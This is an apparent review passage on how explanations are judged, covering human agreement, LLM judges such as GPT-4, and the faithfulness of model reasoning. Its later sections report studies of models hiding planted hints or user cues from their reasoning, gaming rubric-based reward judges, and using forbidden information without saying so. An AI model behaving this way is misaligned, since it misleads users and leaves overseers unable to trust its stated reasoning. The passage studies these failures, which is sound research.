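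It still improves on earlier collections. Raw agreement was 0.70 and alpha 0.34 for decompositions from the Entailer program, and 0.61 and 0.31 for those written by GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the published alpha of 0.31 must come from more than two raters per item or from labels other than yes or no. With two raters giving yes-or-no labels, chance disagreement cannot exceed one half, so a raw agreement of 0.61 allows an alpha of at most 1 − 0.39/0.5 = 0.22.

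A bigger concern is that four of the paper's authors did all the rating, after writing the rules together. One of them rated every item, so the alpha of 0.53 measures how well that author agreed with three close colleagues. People who had only read the rules might agree less.

The final labels are probably better than 0.53 suggests, because the raters discussed every item that had one passing and one failing score. They attributed most of these disagreements to mistakes, such as overlooking one of the 30-odd conditions. If they were right, the rules left little room for differences of opinion but were hard to apply without mistakes.

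The raters found at least one irrelevant premise in 49 percent of the decompositions and at least one redundant premise in 36 percent. The first figure includes premises that scored 3 out of 5 for relevance, so some of those decompositions may contain nothing as irrelevant as the sentence about steel mills.

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) applied the same criteria to 320 short texts that people had written on debate websites. Three of the researchers rated each text from 1 to 3 on 15 qualities, including the three informal-logic criteria and cogency. The table covers the 304 texts that all three considered arguments.

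| Quality | Alpha of the best-agreeing pair | All three raters agreed | Majority score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.46 | 27% | 51 texts |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 33% | 124 texts |
| Sufficiency | 0.44 | 37% | 13 texts |
| Cogency | 0.44 | 40% | 23 texts |

These alphas are lower than RDTE's, even though they come from whichever two raters agreed most. In an earlier trial with simpler instructions, seven of the researchers rated 20 comments, and alpha was no higher than 0.22 for any quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the final ratings by noting that at least two of the three raters agreed on more than 90 percent of the texts for each quality in the table. But if three people chose among three scores at random, at least two would agree 78 percent of the time.

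One of their examples argues that plastic water bottles pollute the land and should be legal only for emergencies. All three raters gave it 3 for relevance and 2 for sufficiency. They disagreed on whether its premises were acceptable. One rater gave it full marks for cogency, although by definition a cogent argument must have sufficient premises.

Agreement can be much higher. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, had three people decide whether paragraphs from student essays gave sufficient support for their claims. On 433 paragraphs, observed agreement was 91 percent and alpha was 0.77. Each judgement was a single yes-or-no answer, the approach that Weir and colleagues blamed for the noise in earlier collections. But the raters had first worked through 20 arguments together, using guidelines the researchers had developed on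 64 others. Agreement seems to depend on raters sharing a standard, whether they learn it in training or from a long list of conditions.

The essays may also have been easier to judge than the decompositions in RDTE. A typical insufficient paragraph claimed that tourism harms natural habitats and gave only one example, the Great Barrier Reef. The RDTE decompositions come from a program's search for proofs, and many of them come close to proving their conclusions.

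The raters' remaining disagreements about the essays were often about a single word. One student wrote that watching too much television "can" harm communication skills and gave one example, children who watch cartoons instead of meeting their classmates. One example is enough to show that something can happen, but raters tended to overlook the "can" and mark such arguments as insufficient. They also disagreed about how much support a claim needs when it uses a vague word such as "many".

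Another way to raise agreement is to ask only questions that don't depend on the rater's values. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) extends the three criteria to eight and restricts them to faults that any informed reader should recognize. For example, an argument that acting early on climate change costs less than doing nothing has to address the costs of both. Anyone can check whether it does, however they value the welfare of future generations. Two coders reached "good" to "very good" agreement after substantial training, though agreement varied between criteria. However, such a checklist leaves out the disputed questions, including many about acceptability.

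### GPT-4 and the RDTE ratings

Weir and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the human raters and compared its sufficiency scores with theirs. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put all the items in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.61 for the science questions and 0.44 for the Wikipedia questions. Agreement was therefore substantial but far from complete. Weir and colleagues did not test whether models rate relevance, redundancy or factuality as people do.

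They also tested whether models could separate passing decompositions from failing ones. Precision is the share of the decompositions a model passes that people also passed. Recall is the share of the decompositions people passed that the model also passes. The F0.5 score combines them and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Model | Science | Wikipedia |
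|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the RDTE rules and examples | 59 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with an older, simpler prompt | 44 | 48 |
| ChatGPT with the RDTE rules and examples | 36 | 35 |
| Entailer | 48 | 38 |
| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings | 66 | 56 |

A program that passed everything would score about 32 if 27 percent of the items deserved to pass, and ChatGPT barely did better. The detailed rules helped GPT-4, particularly on the science questions, but its scores also benefited from a stricter pass mark. A rating of 4 or 5 from a person counted as a pass. GPT-4's 4s were evidently weaker endorsements than people's, and counting them as passes gave worse results, so only its 5s counted.

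The classifier in the last row is a small model distilled from GPT-4. GPT-4 rated about 24,000 decompositions for each kind of question, and the small model learned to predict whether GPT-4 would pass them. It then scored higher than GPT-4. On the science questions, its precision was 68 percent and its recall 57 percent, compared with 55 and 90 percent for GPT-4, so it scored higher only because F0.5 favors precision. If precision and recall had equal weight, GPT-4 would score about 68 and the small model about 62.

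Favoring precision makes sense for a program that searches for proofs, because one bad step can send it down a useless branch, while a rejected good step can often be replaced. It makes less sense for grading finished explanations, because a grader with 57 percent recall would fail 43 percent of the arguments that people considered sufficient.

### A student graded by its teacher

Weir and colleagues used the distilled models in TREEWISE, their program for answering multiple-choice questions with entailment trees. They compared it with an otherwise identical version whose models had not learned from GPT-4's ratings.

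| Questions and source | Accuracy without → with distilled models | Tree quality without → with distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Science, using a collection of facts | 72.8 → 79.2 | 71.6 → 75.2 |
| Science, using Wikipedia | 69.0 → 73.2 | 71.9 → 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, using Wikipedia | 46.1 → 51.3 | 62.9 → 66.6 |

Both measures improved, but the evidence for better trees is much weaker, because GPT-4 graded the trees and models distilled from GPT-4 chose which decompositions to keep. If GPT-4 overrates arguments that mention the right topic but skip a step, the distilled models will learn to keep such arguments, and GPT-4 will then give the resulting trees high scores. Tree scores could therefore rise even if people saw no improvement.

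The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it is measured against the correct answers, not GPT-4's judgement of the reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the wrong options for HotpotQA, but both versions were tested with the same ones. The gains are about 22 and 14 more correct answers on the 340 science questions, and about 22 more on the 419 HotpotQA questions.

A program can choose more right answers without explaining them better. When Weir and colleagues tested one of the simpler tree builders on HotpotQA, the distilled model raised its tree quality slightly, from 58.6 to 58.8, but lowered its accuracy from 49.4 to 47.5. Blind human ratings of trees from both versions would have been a better test of quality.

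### The television trees

Sanders and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 600 completed trees from TV-TREES, their system for television clips. Paid online workers, selected through a trial task, rated 200 of them. Half of the 600 trees used only dialogue as evidence, and the other half, the multimodal trees, also used video.

A composite score combines a tree's average acceptability (a), sufficiency (s), distinctness (d) and relevance (r):

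S = [a + s + 0.5 × (d + r)] / 3

| Rater and trees | Acceptability | Relevance | Distinctness | Sufficiency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 58.4 | 99.6 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4, multimodal | 61.0 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4, all | 59.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 76.0 |
| People, text only | 65.6 | 93.9 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 78.9 |
| People, multimodal | 51.8 | 98.1 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 72.9 |
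| People, all | 58.7 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 75.9 |

The overall composites, 76.0 and 75.9, are almost the same, and Sanders and colleagues describe the human and machine scores as closely aligned. But GPT-4 rated the multimodal trees 3.5 points above the text-only trees, whereas people rated them 6 points below. A developer relying on GPT-4's scores would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one relying on human scores about whether adding video improved the trees.

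Most of this reversal comes from acceptability, which depends on whether the clip supports the lowest-level premises. GPT-4 scored the multimodal trees about 9 points higher than people did and the text-only trees 7 points lower, so the differences nearly cancel in the overall average. Sanders and colleagues' own error analysis fits the human ratings better than GPT-4's. They examined 120 complete trees that supported wrong answers and attributed a third of the errors to the video evidence, including mistaken colors and characters.

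Applying the formula to the overall averages gives a composite of about 82 for both GPT-4 and people, not the published 76. This is probably because some trees consist of a single statement, so they have no reasoning steps to rate for relevance, distinctness or sufficiency. Every split in a tree produces two branches, so a tree with up to three levels has one, three, five or seven statements. The researchers sampled evenly by size, which suggests that about a quarter of the trees had only one statement. If the composite for those trees is their acceptability, the calculation comes within half a point of all six published figures. Acceptability would then make up about half of the composite instead of a third, which helps explain why it could reverse the ranking.

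One of the human figures must be wrong, however. The average distinctness is 91.7 for all trees but 88.8 and 91.2 for the two groups, and an overall average must lie between the averages of its parts. Two equal groups would give 90.0. The error is too small to affect the comparison of composites.

Even if GPT-4's average scores had matched people's on both groups of trees, this would not show that they agreed on individual trees. If people pass the first five of ten explanations and a model passes the last five, both have a pass rate of 50 percent, but they disagree on every one. On relevance, people judged about 4 percent of premises irrelevant and GPT-4 only 0.4 percent, so GPT-4 could find at most a tenth of the premises that people would reject.

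Among the scores that use a model's probabilities, REV and RORA have at least some support from human ratings, while Argument-based Consistency has none.

### Newer judges

The GPT-4 results for RDTE come from a June 2023 version of the model, and current models are far more capable. Later studies also use better tests, with several raters and item-by-item comparisons, but few use the three informal-logic criteria.

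An early example is *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), in which five people rated each of 3,500 explanations for answers to everyday-reasoning questions. The study compared the majority ratings with those of four language models. GPT-4o, the best overall, had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. The highest correlation for any model was 0.93, on whether an explanation showed the difference between the possible answers. Correlations were lowest on whether an explanation contained unnecessary information, where no model exceeded 0.54. That question covers both irrelevance and redundancy, so relevance was again a weak point for the models.

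Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace a missing human rater. They picked two of the five raters at random and compared their combined ratings with the majority of all five. Adding a model as a third rater gave a correlation of 0.83, while adding a third person gave 0.89. With three or more people, adding a model made almost no difference or slightly reduced agreement. The comparison between a model and a third person somewhat favors the person, whose vote was already part of the five-person majority. Even so, it supports Brassard and colleagues' advice to use models for development and filtering and to have people make the final evaluation.

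Experts can agree very well when they have a specific checklist. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the outcomes of Korean court cases and explain their reasoning. The researchers used the court's judgment to list the issues a good answer should address. In a dispute over life insurance, for example, one issue is whether an external event caused the death. A rater checks whether the answer mentions each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it.

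Two groups of lawyers rated answers to 44 cases in this way, and the alpha between them was 0.87. Alpha ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and commercial models from OpenAI and Google, but was only 0.20 between the lawyers and Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

The results are encouraging, but the task is easier than judging an argument without a reference. The checklist supplies the court's conclusions, so a rater doesn't have to work out which are right. Half of the ten points also depend on whether the final outcome is correct, which leaves little room for disagreement. A person who asks a chatbot a new legal question has no court judgment to check the answer against.

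Lee and colleagues examined one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, more closely and found it more lenient than the lawyers. It gave credit for wrong legal concepts that resembled the right ones, and it seldom rejected an answer that the lawyers accepted. This is a serious fault in a judge of reasoning, because readers need help noticing plausible errors.

Models also agreed with each other more when they used the checklist than when they gave a single rating from 0 to 10, even though the prompt for the single rating included the full court judgment. That supports Weir and colleagues' decision to replace one broad question with specific conditions. It doesn't show that the models were right, since models that share a lenient standard will also agree.

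High agreement is also common on simple yes-or-no questions. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on tasks such as detecting harmful text and checking a statement against a reference, and the better ones closely matched the human labels. But one person wrote all the labels, so we can't tell whether a mismatch is the model's mistake or a point on which reasonable people differ.

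GPT-5.5's success in Dhole and colleagues' test of argument pairs is strong evidence that a current model can predict which of two ordinary arguments people prefer overall. It doesn't show whether the model can tell if an argument's fault is a false premise, an irrelevant premise or a missing step.

### Length

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer explanations. This matters particularly for sufficiency, because a long explanation can look well supported even if its extra sentences add nothing.

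Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, tried to correct for length. Their method builds an explanation from the steps with the most support across several models' solutions to a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 compared this explanation with a randomly chosen alternative for the same answer, assessing how well each was grounded, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether it had gaps. It judged each of 1,619 pairs in both orders, since judges can also favor whichever text comes first. The researchers then estimated its preferences if both explanations had been equally long.

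| Questions | Preference before correction | Preference at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Medicine | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Length had hidden part of the method's advantage on the murder mysteries and exaggerated it on the science questions. After correcting for length, the estimated preference on the science questions could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.63. That range includes 0.5, which would mean the judge chose each explanation equally often, so the preference is no longer clear. A researcher who tested only on science questions and ignored length could have reported an improvement that was largely due to longer text.

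Human raters may also reward length. Stab and Gurevych found that one of their three raters marked far fewer arguments as insufficient than the others did, and that the disputed arguments had comparatively many premises. If human raters do reward length, a judge can agree with them more closely by sharing their bias.

It is also hard to decide how much of the effect of length to remove. Including the museum's rule as well as the day makes the traveler's explanation longer, but also much better. A correction for length assumes that extra words affect the judge equally wherever they appear, so it can penalize an explanation for including a premise it needs. A better test would add sentences that contribute nothing and check whether the score rises.

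Parulekar and colleagues tested how quickly and accurately 18 students could find the main step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. The students were faster with the new format than with the alternatives, and about as accurate. They didn't rate which explanation had better reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether people share the judge's preferences.

### Are the criteria distinct?

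Separate scores for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency are useful only if they measure different things. If a rater forms a general impression of an argument and then gives every criterion a similar score, the three scores repeat the same information.

In Wachsmuth and colleagues' collection, human ratings of the three criteria were moderately correlated, at 0.51 between acceptability and relevance, 0.53 between acceptability and sufficiency, and 0.56 between relevance and sufficiency. Some correlation is expected, since premises can't be sufficient unless they are relevant. But the alphas between the two best-agreeing raters on a single criterion were only 0.44 to 0.47. One person's scores for relevance and sufficiency thus seem to have matched each other at least as well as two people's scores for relevance did. The two statistics are not quite equivalent, because alpha also falls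 when one rater is stricter than another, but the pattern still suggests that each rater's general impression influenced the separate scores.

Cogency was hardly distinct from sufficiency (correlation 0.84), so a program that predicted cogency well on this collection might have learned little about acceptability or relevance.

In RDTE, part of the overlap comes from the caps on the sufficiency score, so even a model that follows the rules perfectly will produce correlated scores. Brassard and colleagues also worried about writing quality, since well-written explanations usually score well on everything else. They had GPT-3.5 make some poor explanations more fluent without giving it information that would help improve their content. This makes it harder for a judge to succeed by rewarding good prose.

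The most detailed recent evidence on whether a machine's ratings are distinct comes from *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different kind of explanation. Its explanations are of statistical predictions, such as a list of the facts that most influenced a forecast that a customer would cancel a phone contract. GPT-5.4 rated thousands of these on eight qualities, each time taking the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or ordinary user.

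Some of the qualities clearly differed, in a pattern that a judge with a single general impression would not produce. The role accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in perceived simplicity but only 4 percent of the variation in transparency, meaning how clearly the explanations revealed the statistical model's workings. The method used to produce the explanation accounted for 19 percent of the variation in simplicity and 81 percent in transparency. However, ratings of simplicity, clarity and overall interpretability were strongly correlated, so the three may mostly measure one quality.

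Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also had 48 people rate four of the text explanations on the same qualities. Across the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the rank correlation between people's average ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.69. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because differences between the qualities can raise the correlation. If both people and the model find such explanations clear but not very helpful for deciding what to do, they will rate all of them high for clarity and low for usefulness. The overall correlation will then be strong even if people and the model disagree about which explanation is clearest.

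The correlations on individual qualities ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for how well an explanation helped someone act on a prediction. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only four explanations. Four items have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly about 4 percent of the time.

Changing one feature of an explanation at a time would test more directly whether the criteria are distinct. Adding "Steel mills employ thousands of people" to a good explanation of why steel conducts electricity should lower its relevance score but not its acceptability score. Replacing "Steel is a metal" with a false but equally relevant premise should lower the acceptability score but not the relevance score. If both changes lower every score by the same amount, the judge is not scoring the criteria separately.

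## What a high score does not show

High scores for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, if accurate, mean that an explanation gives good grounds for believing its claim, but not that the model reached its answer on those grounds.

### Did the model use these reasons?

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to separate an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility. A system gives an explanation that accurately describes how it decides. Another system that decides differently then replaces it, but the explanation stays the same. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful. A score calculated from the text alone therefore cannot measure faithfulness.

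A high score does not show that a model reached its answer for the reasons it gives. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of her surname but cites her lack of experience. The stated reason may be true, relevant and sufficient in her case, but the model may reject an experienced applicant with the same surname and cite something else. The model's actual reasons don't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether steel conducts electricity, because an argument can be good however the model reached its answer. A proof in geometry, for example, is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first.

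*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tests whether models use the reasoning they write before an answer. It studies a common form of training that rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its reasoning, and measures the reasoning in two ways.

Their *causal importance* metric depends on interrupting the model. A program cuts the reasoning off after k tokens, forces an answer, and records the probability p_k of the answer the model eventually gave. It compares this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

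causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout, causal importance is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few words and then jumps to 0.9, causal importance is about 0.53 bits. The score also depends on when the jump comes. If it comes a tenth of the way through, the score is only about 0.05, even though the opening sentences caused the entire increase.

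The *sufficiency of reasoning* metric tests whether the reasoning settles the answer without the question. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning wherever the exact words appear. GPT-4o-mini then derives an answer from the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. This differs from sufficiency in informal logic because the formula never compares either answer with the correct one, so clear reasoning from false premises can score 1.

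Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on each of 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency of reasoning fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The researchers then repeated the training without reasoning. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly, but it was 18 points more accurate on tasks where either metric was high. In the most extreme case, a Llama model learned to write only "reasoning process here", a phrase from its instructions, before answering a number puzzle.

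Training doesn't always have this effect. On hard mathematics problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency of reasoning from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. Models may learn to use their reasoning mainly when they can't do the task without it. On eight tasks where both metrics had been close to zero, they also rose, to about 0.4 and 0.65, when Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked solutions by a stronger model.

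Tests with planted hints provide evidence from larger and newer models. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, and look at the cases where it changes the model's answer. In those cases, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, compared with 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 in an earlier study. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Many users read only the final answer, so the explanation they see may be much less faithful than the reasoning behind it.

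In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's opinions before asking, for example, how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Among answers that followed the user's opinion, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the difference.

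A language-model judge can't solve this problem by reading more carefully. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. Its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher with its coherence and usefulness ratings, so they mostly reflected how coherent the text was.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could identify the reasoning steps that affected a model's answer. To measure each step's effect, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the setup had no effect, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the original answer from 52 to 94 percent. Judges that saw only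 the text were bad at finding the steps that mattered. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given measurement noise, although all the judges were fairly small Qwen models.

A step with no measured effect may still be needed in the argument. If a model would nearly always work out a subtotal anyway, writing it down doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on that subtotal. Du and colleagues' measure and a relevance score therefore can't replace each other.

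Experiments on the model are a better test of faithfulness than reading its text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which supports the explanation that the names had misled it. Such tests require access to the model, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of the results compared with using the conversation alone.

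### Evidence that something is so, and why it is so

Even a faithful explanation may not be needed as an argument. A driver who sees a barrier across a bridge already knows that the bridge is shut, so "the flood cracked a pier" cannot make the closure any more probable for the driver. Even the correct explanation therefore gets a low score when the score is based on a rise in probability, as happened with the electrician who already knew about steel.

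The usual reply, as with old evidence, is to use the probabilities she would have had without knowing the fact. Before she reached the river, she might have given the closure a probability of 0.01. Learning about the cracked pier would have raised it to 0.95, a gain of 6.6 bits. RORA similarly makes a comparison with a model that sees the question but not the answer.

The size of the gain again depends on what else she forgets. She has to forget the barrier and the detour signs, since they reveal the closure. But suppose she had also heard a flood warning that morning, which raised the probability of a closure to 0.3. If she remembers the warning, the cracked pier gains only 1.7 bits. Comparisons between rival explanations are safer, provided the scorer uses the same starting point for all of them.

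This remedy also gives high scores to evidence that explains nothing. Given the same earlier beliefs, "no car has come over since noon" might raise the probability of a closure from 0.01 to 0.9 and score almost as well as the cracked pier.

Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a measure specifically for explanations in *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (2011). For a fact E and a hypothesis H that explains it,

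explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the fact, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it rules the fact out. Dividing the numerator and denominator by P(H | not E) gives (L − 1) / (L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio with the hypothesis as the premise and the fact as the claim. Explanatory power therefore ranks explanations in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

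Unlike information gain, explanatory power has a fixed maximum. A hypothesis that guarantees a fact scores 1 whether the fact had a probability of one in two or one in a thousand, while the information gain would be 1 bit in the first case and about 10 in the second. Explanatory power also depends on an earlier state of belief, as information gain does. If the driver is already certain that the bridge is shut, "not E" has a probability of zero, and P(H | not E) is undefined under the ordinary definition of conditional probability.

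Neither measure distinguishes a cause from a symptom. Suppose 1,000 children with a fever visit a clinic during a measles outbreak. Of these, 100 have measles, 80 have Koplik spots (small white spots inside the cheeks that are typical of measles), and 72 have both.

| Fact | Proposed explanation | Probability of the fact | Gain in bits | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child has measles | She has the spots | 0.10 to 0.90 | 3.17 | 0.98 |
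| The child has the spots | She has measles | 0.08 to 0.72 | 3.17 | 0.93 |

A child's spots are excellent evidence of measles, but measles explains the spots, not the other way round. Information gain is the same in both directions, and the formula for explanatory power gives a higher value to the spots as an explanation of measles than to measles as an explanation of the spots.

Schupbach and Sprenger would not accept the first row as a counterexample, because they meant their measure only to compare how well hypotheses already known to explain a fact do so. Godden and Zenker make the related point that a scientific hypothesis usually explains or predicts the evidence for it, but a claim in everyday argument need not explain or predict the reasons given for it.

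A scorer therefore needs causal knowledge as well as probabilities. One way to test whether something is a cause is to imagine changing it. Removing the spots would not cure the child, whereas preventing the infection would have prevented the spots. The scorer also needs the reader's question. The spots deserve a high score as an answer to a parent who asks, "How do you know it's measles?", but they don't answer "Why did my daughter get measles?"

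### Objections and readers

In *Manifest Rationality*, Johnson argued that a complete argument needs not only reasons and a claim but also a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer responds to objections and alternative positions. Godden and Zenker leave rebuttals out of their analysis, though they note that a broader sufficiency criterion could cover them. The automatic scores mostly assess only the reasons an explanation gives.

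Some of these scores penalize an explanation for answering an objection. Suppose an explanation tells the traveler that today is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays, then adds, "The special Monday openings for the festival ended last week." If she has never heard of the festival, the extra sentence leaves her probability of a closure at 0.96, so it counts as redundant. But if she has just seen a festival poster, the first two premises might raise that probability only to 0.6, and the extra sentence then raises it to 0.96, a gain of 0.68 bits.

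An explanation that answers an objection can therefore get a higher probability score if the score is based on the beliefs of someone who has the objection in mind. A scoring program could use a language model to list likely objections, then add each one to the reader's information and check whether the claim still reaches the threshold. Someone would have to decide which objections are serious enough to include. Govier warned of a regress, because a reply to an objection is itself an argument and would need its own dialectical tier.

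An explanation can also answer every objection and still not help its reader. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) draw on research in science education, where a good explanation helps students understand how or why something happens. Their scoring rubric requires evaluators to specify the task, the audience and the audience's goal before judging. When they applied it to explanations of reasoning and language tasks, they found that wordiness was the main fault in the weak explanations written by language models. But they had specified an audience of language researchers, and a beginner might need some of the extra words.

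Asking readers whether an explanation helped isn't enough either. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted one decision aid more but performed better with another. In a second experiment, easy scientific arguments convinced lay readers more than difficult ones and led them to underestimate the limits of their knowledge. A better test would give readers a task that depends on understanding the explanation. For example, someone who understands why steel conducts electricity should be able to predict that copper does too, but someone who has only accepted the claim about steel may not.

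### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Schuff and colleagues tested this on ten systems from a public leaderboard for HotpotQA. These systems explain an answer by selecting sentences from Wikipedia articles. The leaderboard ranks them by how well their answers and chosen sentences match those of human annotators.

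The researchers also made five artificial systems, for example by pairing correct answers with random sentences. They had 75 online workers rate the output, with five workers assigned to each system. The workers judged, among other things, whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlations between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings fell over time from moderately positive to low, and some became negative.

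This fits Goodhart's law, but ten real systems are too few to establish a trend, because a single unusual one could change a correlation a lot. In addition, the scores measured overlap with human answers rather than acceptability, relevance or sufficiency.

Training optimizes a model for a score more strongly than a leaderboard does, because it updates the model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model can raise its score by improving its answers or by exploiting the judge's biases. Reward hacking occurs when the bias grows while true quality stays the same or falls.

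Researchers have recently trained models on checklists of criteria, with a language model judging whether each criterion is met. This is close to how a judge would apply the three informal-logic scores, though the experiments did not use those scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the results. They counted how many of the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied were rejected by all three stronger models.

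| Training judge | Medicine: newly credited but rejected | Science: newly credited but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger judge therefore greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Some of the mistakes would also affect informal-logic scores. In 21 percent of the wrongly credited cases, the judge checked only for the right general topic, much as GPT-4's relevance prompt for the television trees gave full marks for a shared entity. In another 17 percent, the main claim was present but a required reason, contrast or qualification was missing.

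Even with the stronger training judge, the checklist did not cover important faults. Judges using it preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

The way a score combines its criteria can make this worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on the weighted sum of medical criteria raised its score on such criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The weighted sum had let the model make up for missing the crucial advice by adding many easier items. Length was not the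 main cause, since cutting the answers by 42 percent did not change the score on the physicians' criteria.

Requiring related criteria to be satisfied together, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. Sanders and colleagues' composite has the same weakness as the sum because it averages the criteria. A model trained on it could make up for a false premise by adding relevant and distinct ones. Weir and colleagues' caps protect better against this, since one clearly false premise limits the sufficiency score no matter how good the other premises are.

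Training can also reward unfaithful explanations. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) put the solution to a mathematics problem in a model's prompt and told the model not to use it. A reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, gave correct responses lower scores if they mentioned using the solution. They then trained models using the reward model's scores, both in this setting and in one about gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained models relied more on the forbidden information, but their explanations did not disclose this proportionately more often.

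To remedy this, Ferreira and colleagues told the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. This reduced misleading explanations in both settings. The method works only if developers know which information to remove, which is easy in an experiment but harder in ordinary use.

Some scores hold up better as training targets. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency of reasoning to the reward for a correct answer. Training on one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as when only correct answers were rewarded. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and that score rose as well. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the sufficiency reward and rated the finished reasoning for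 qualities such as concrete steps, so the ratings might have missed faults that it tends to overlook.

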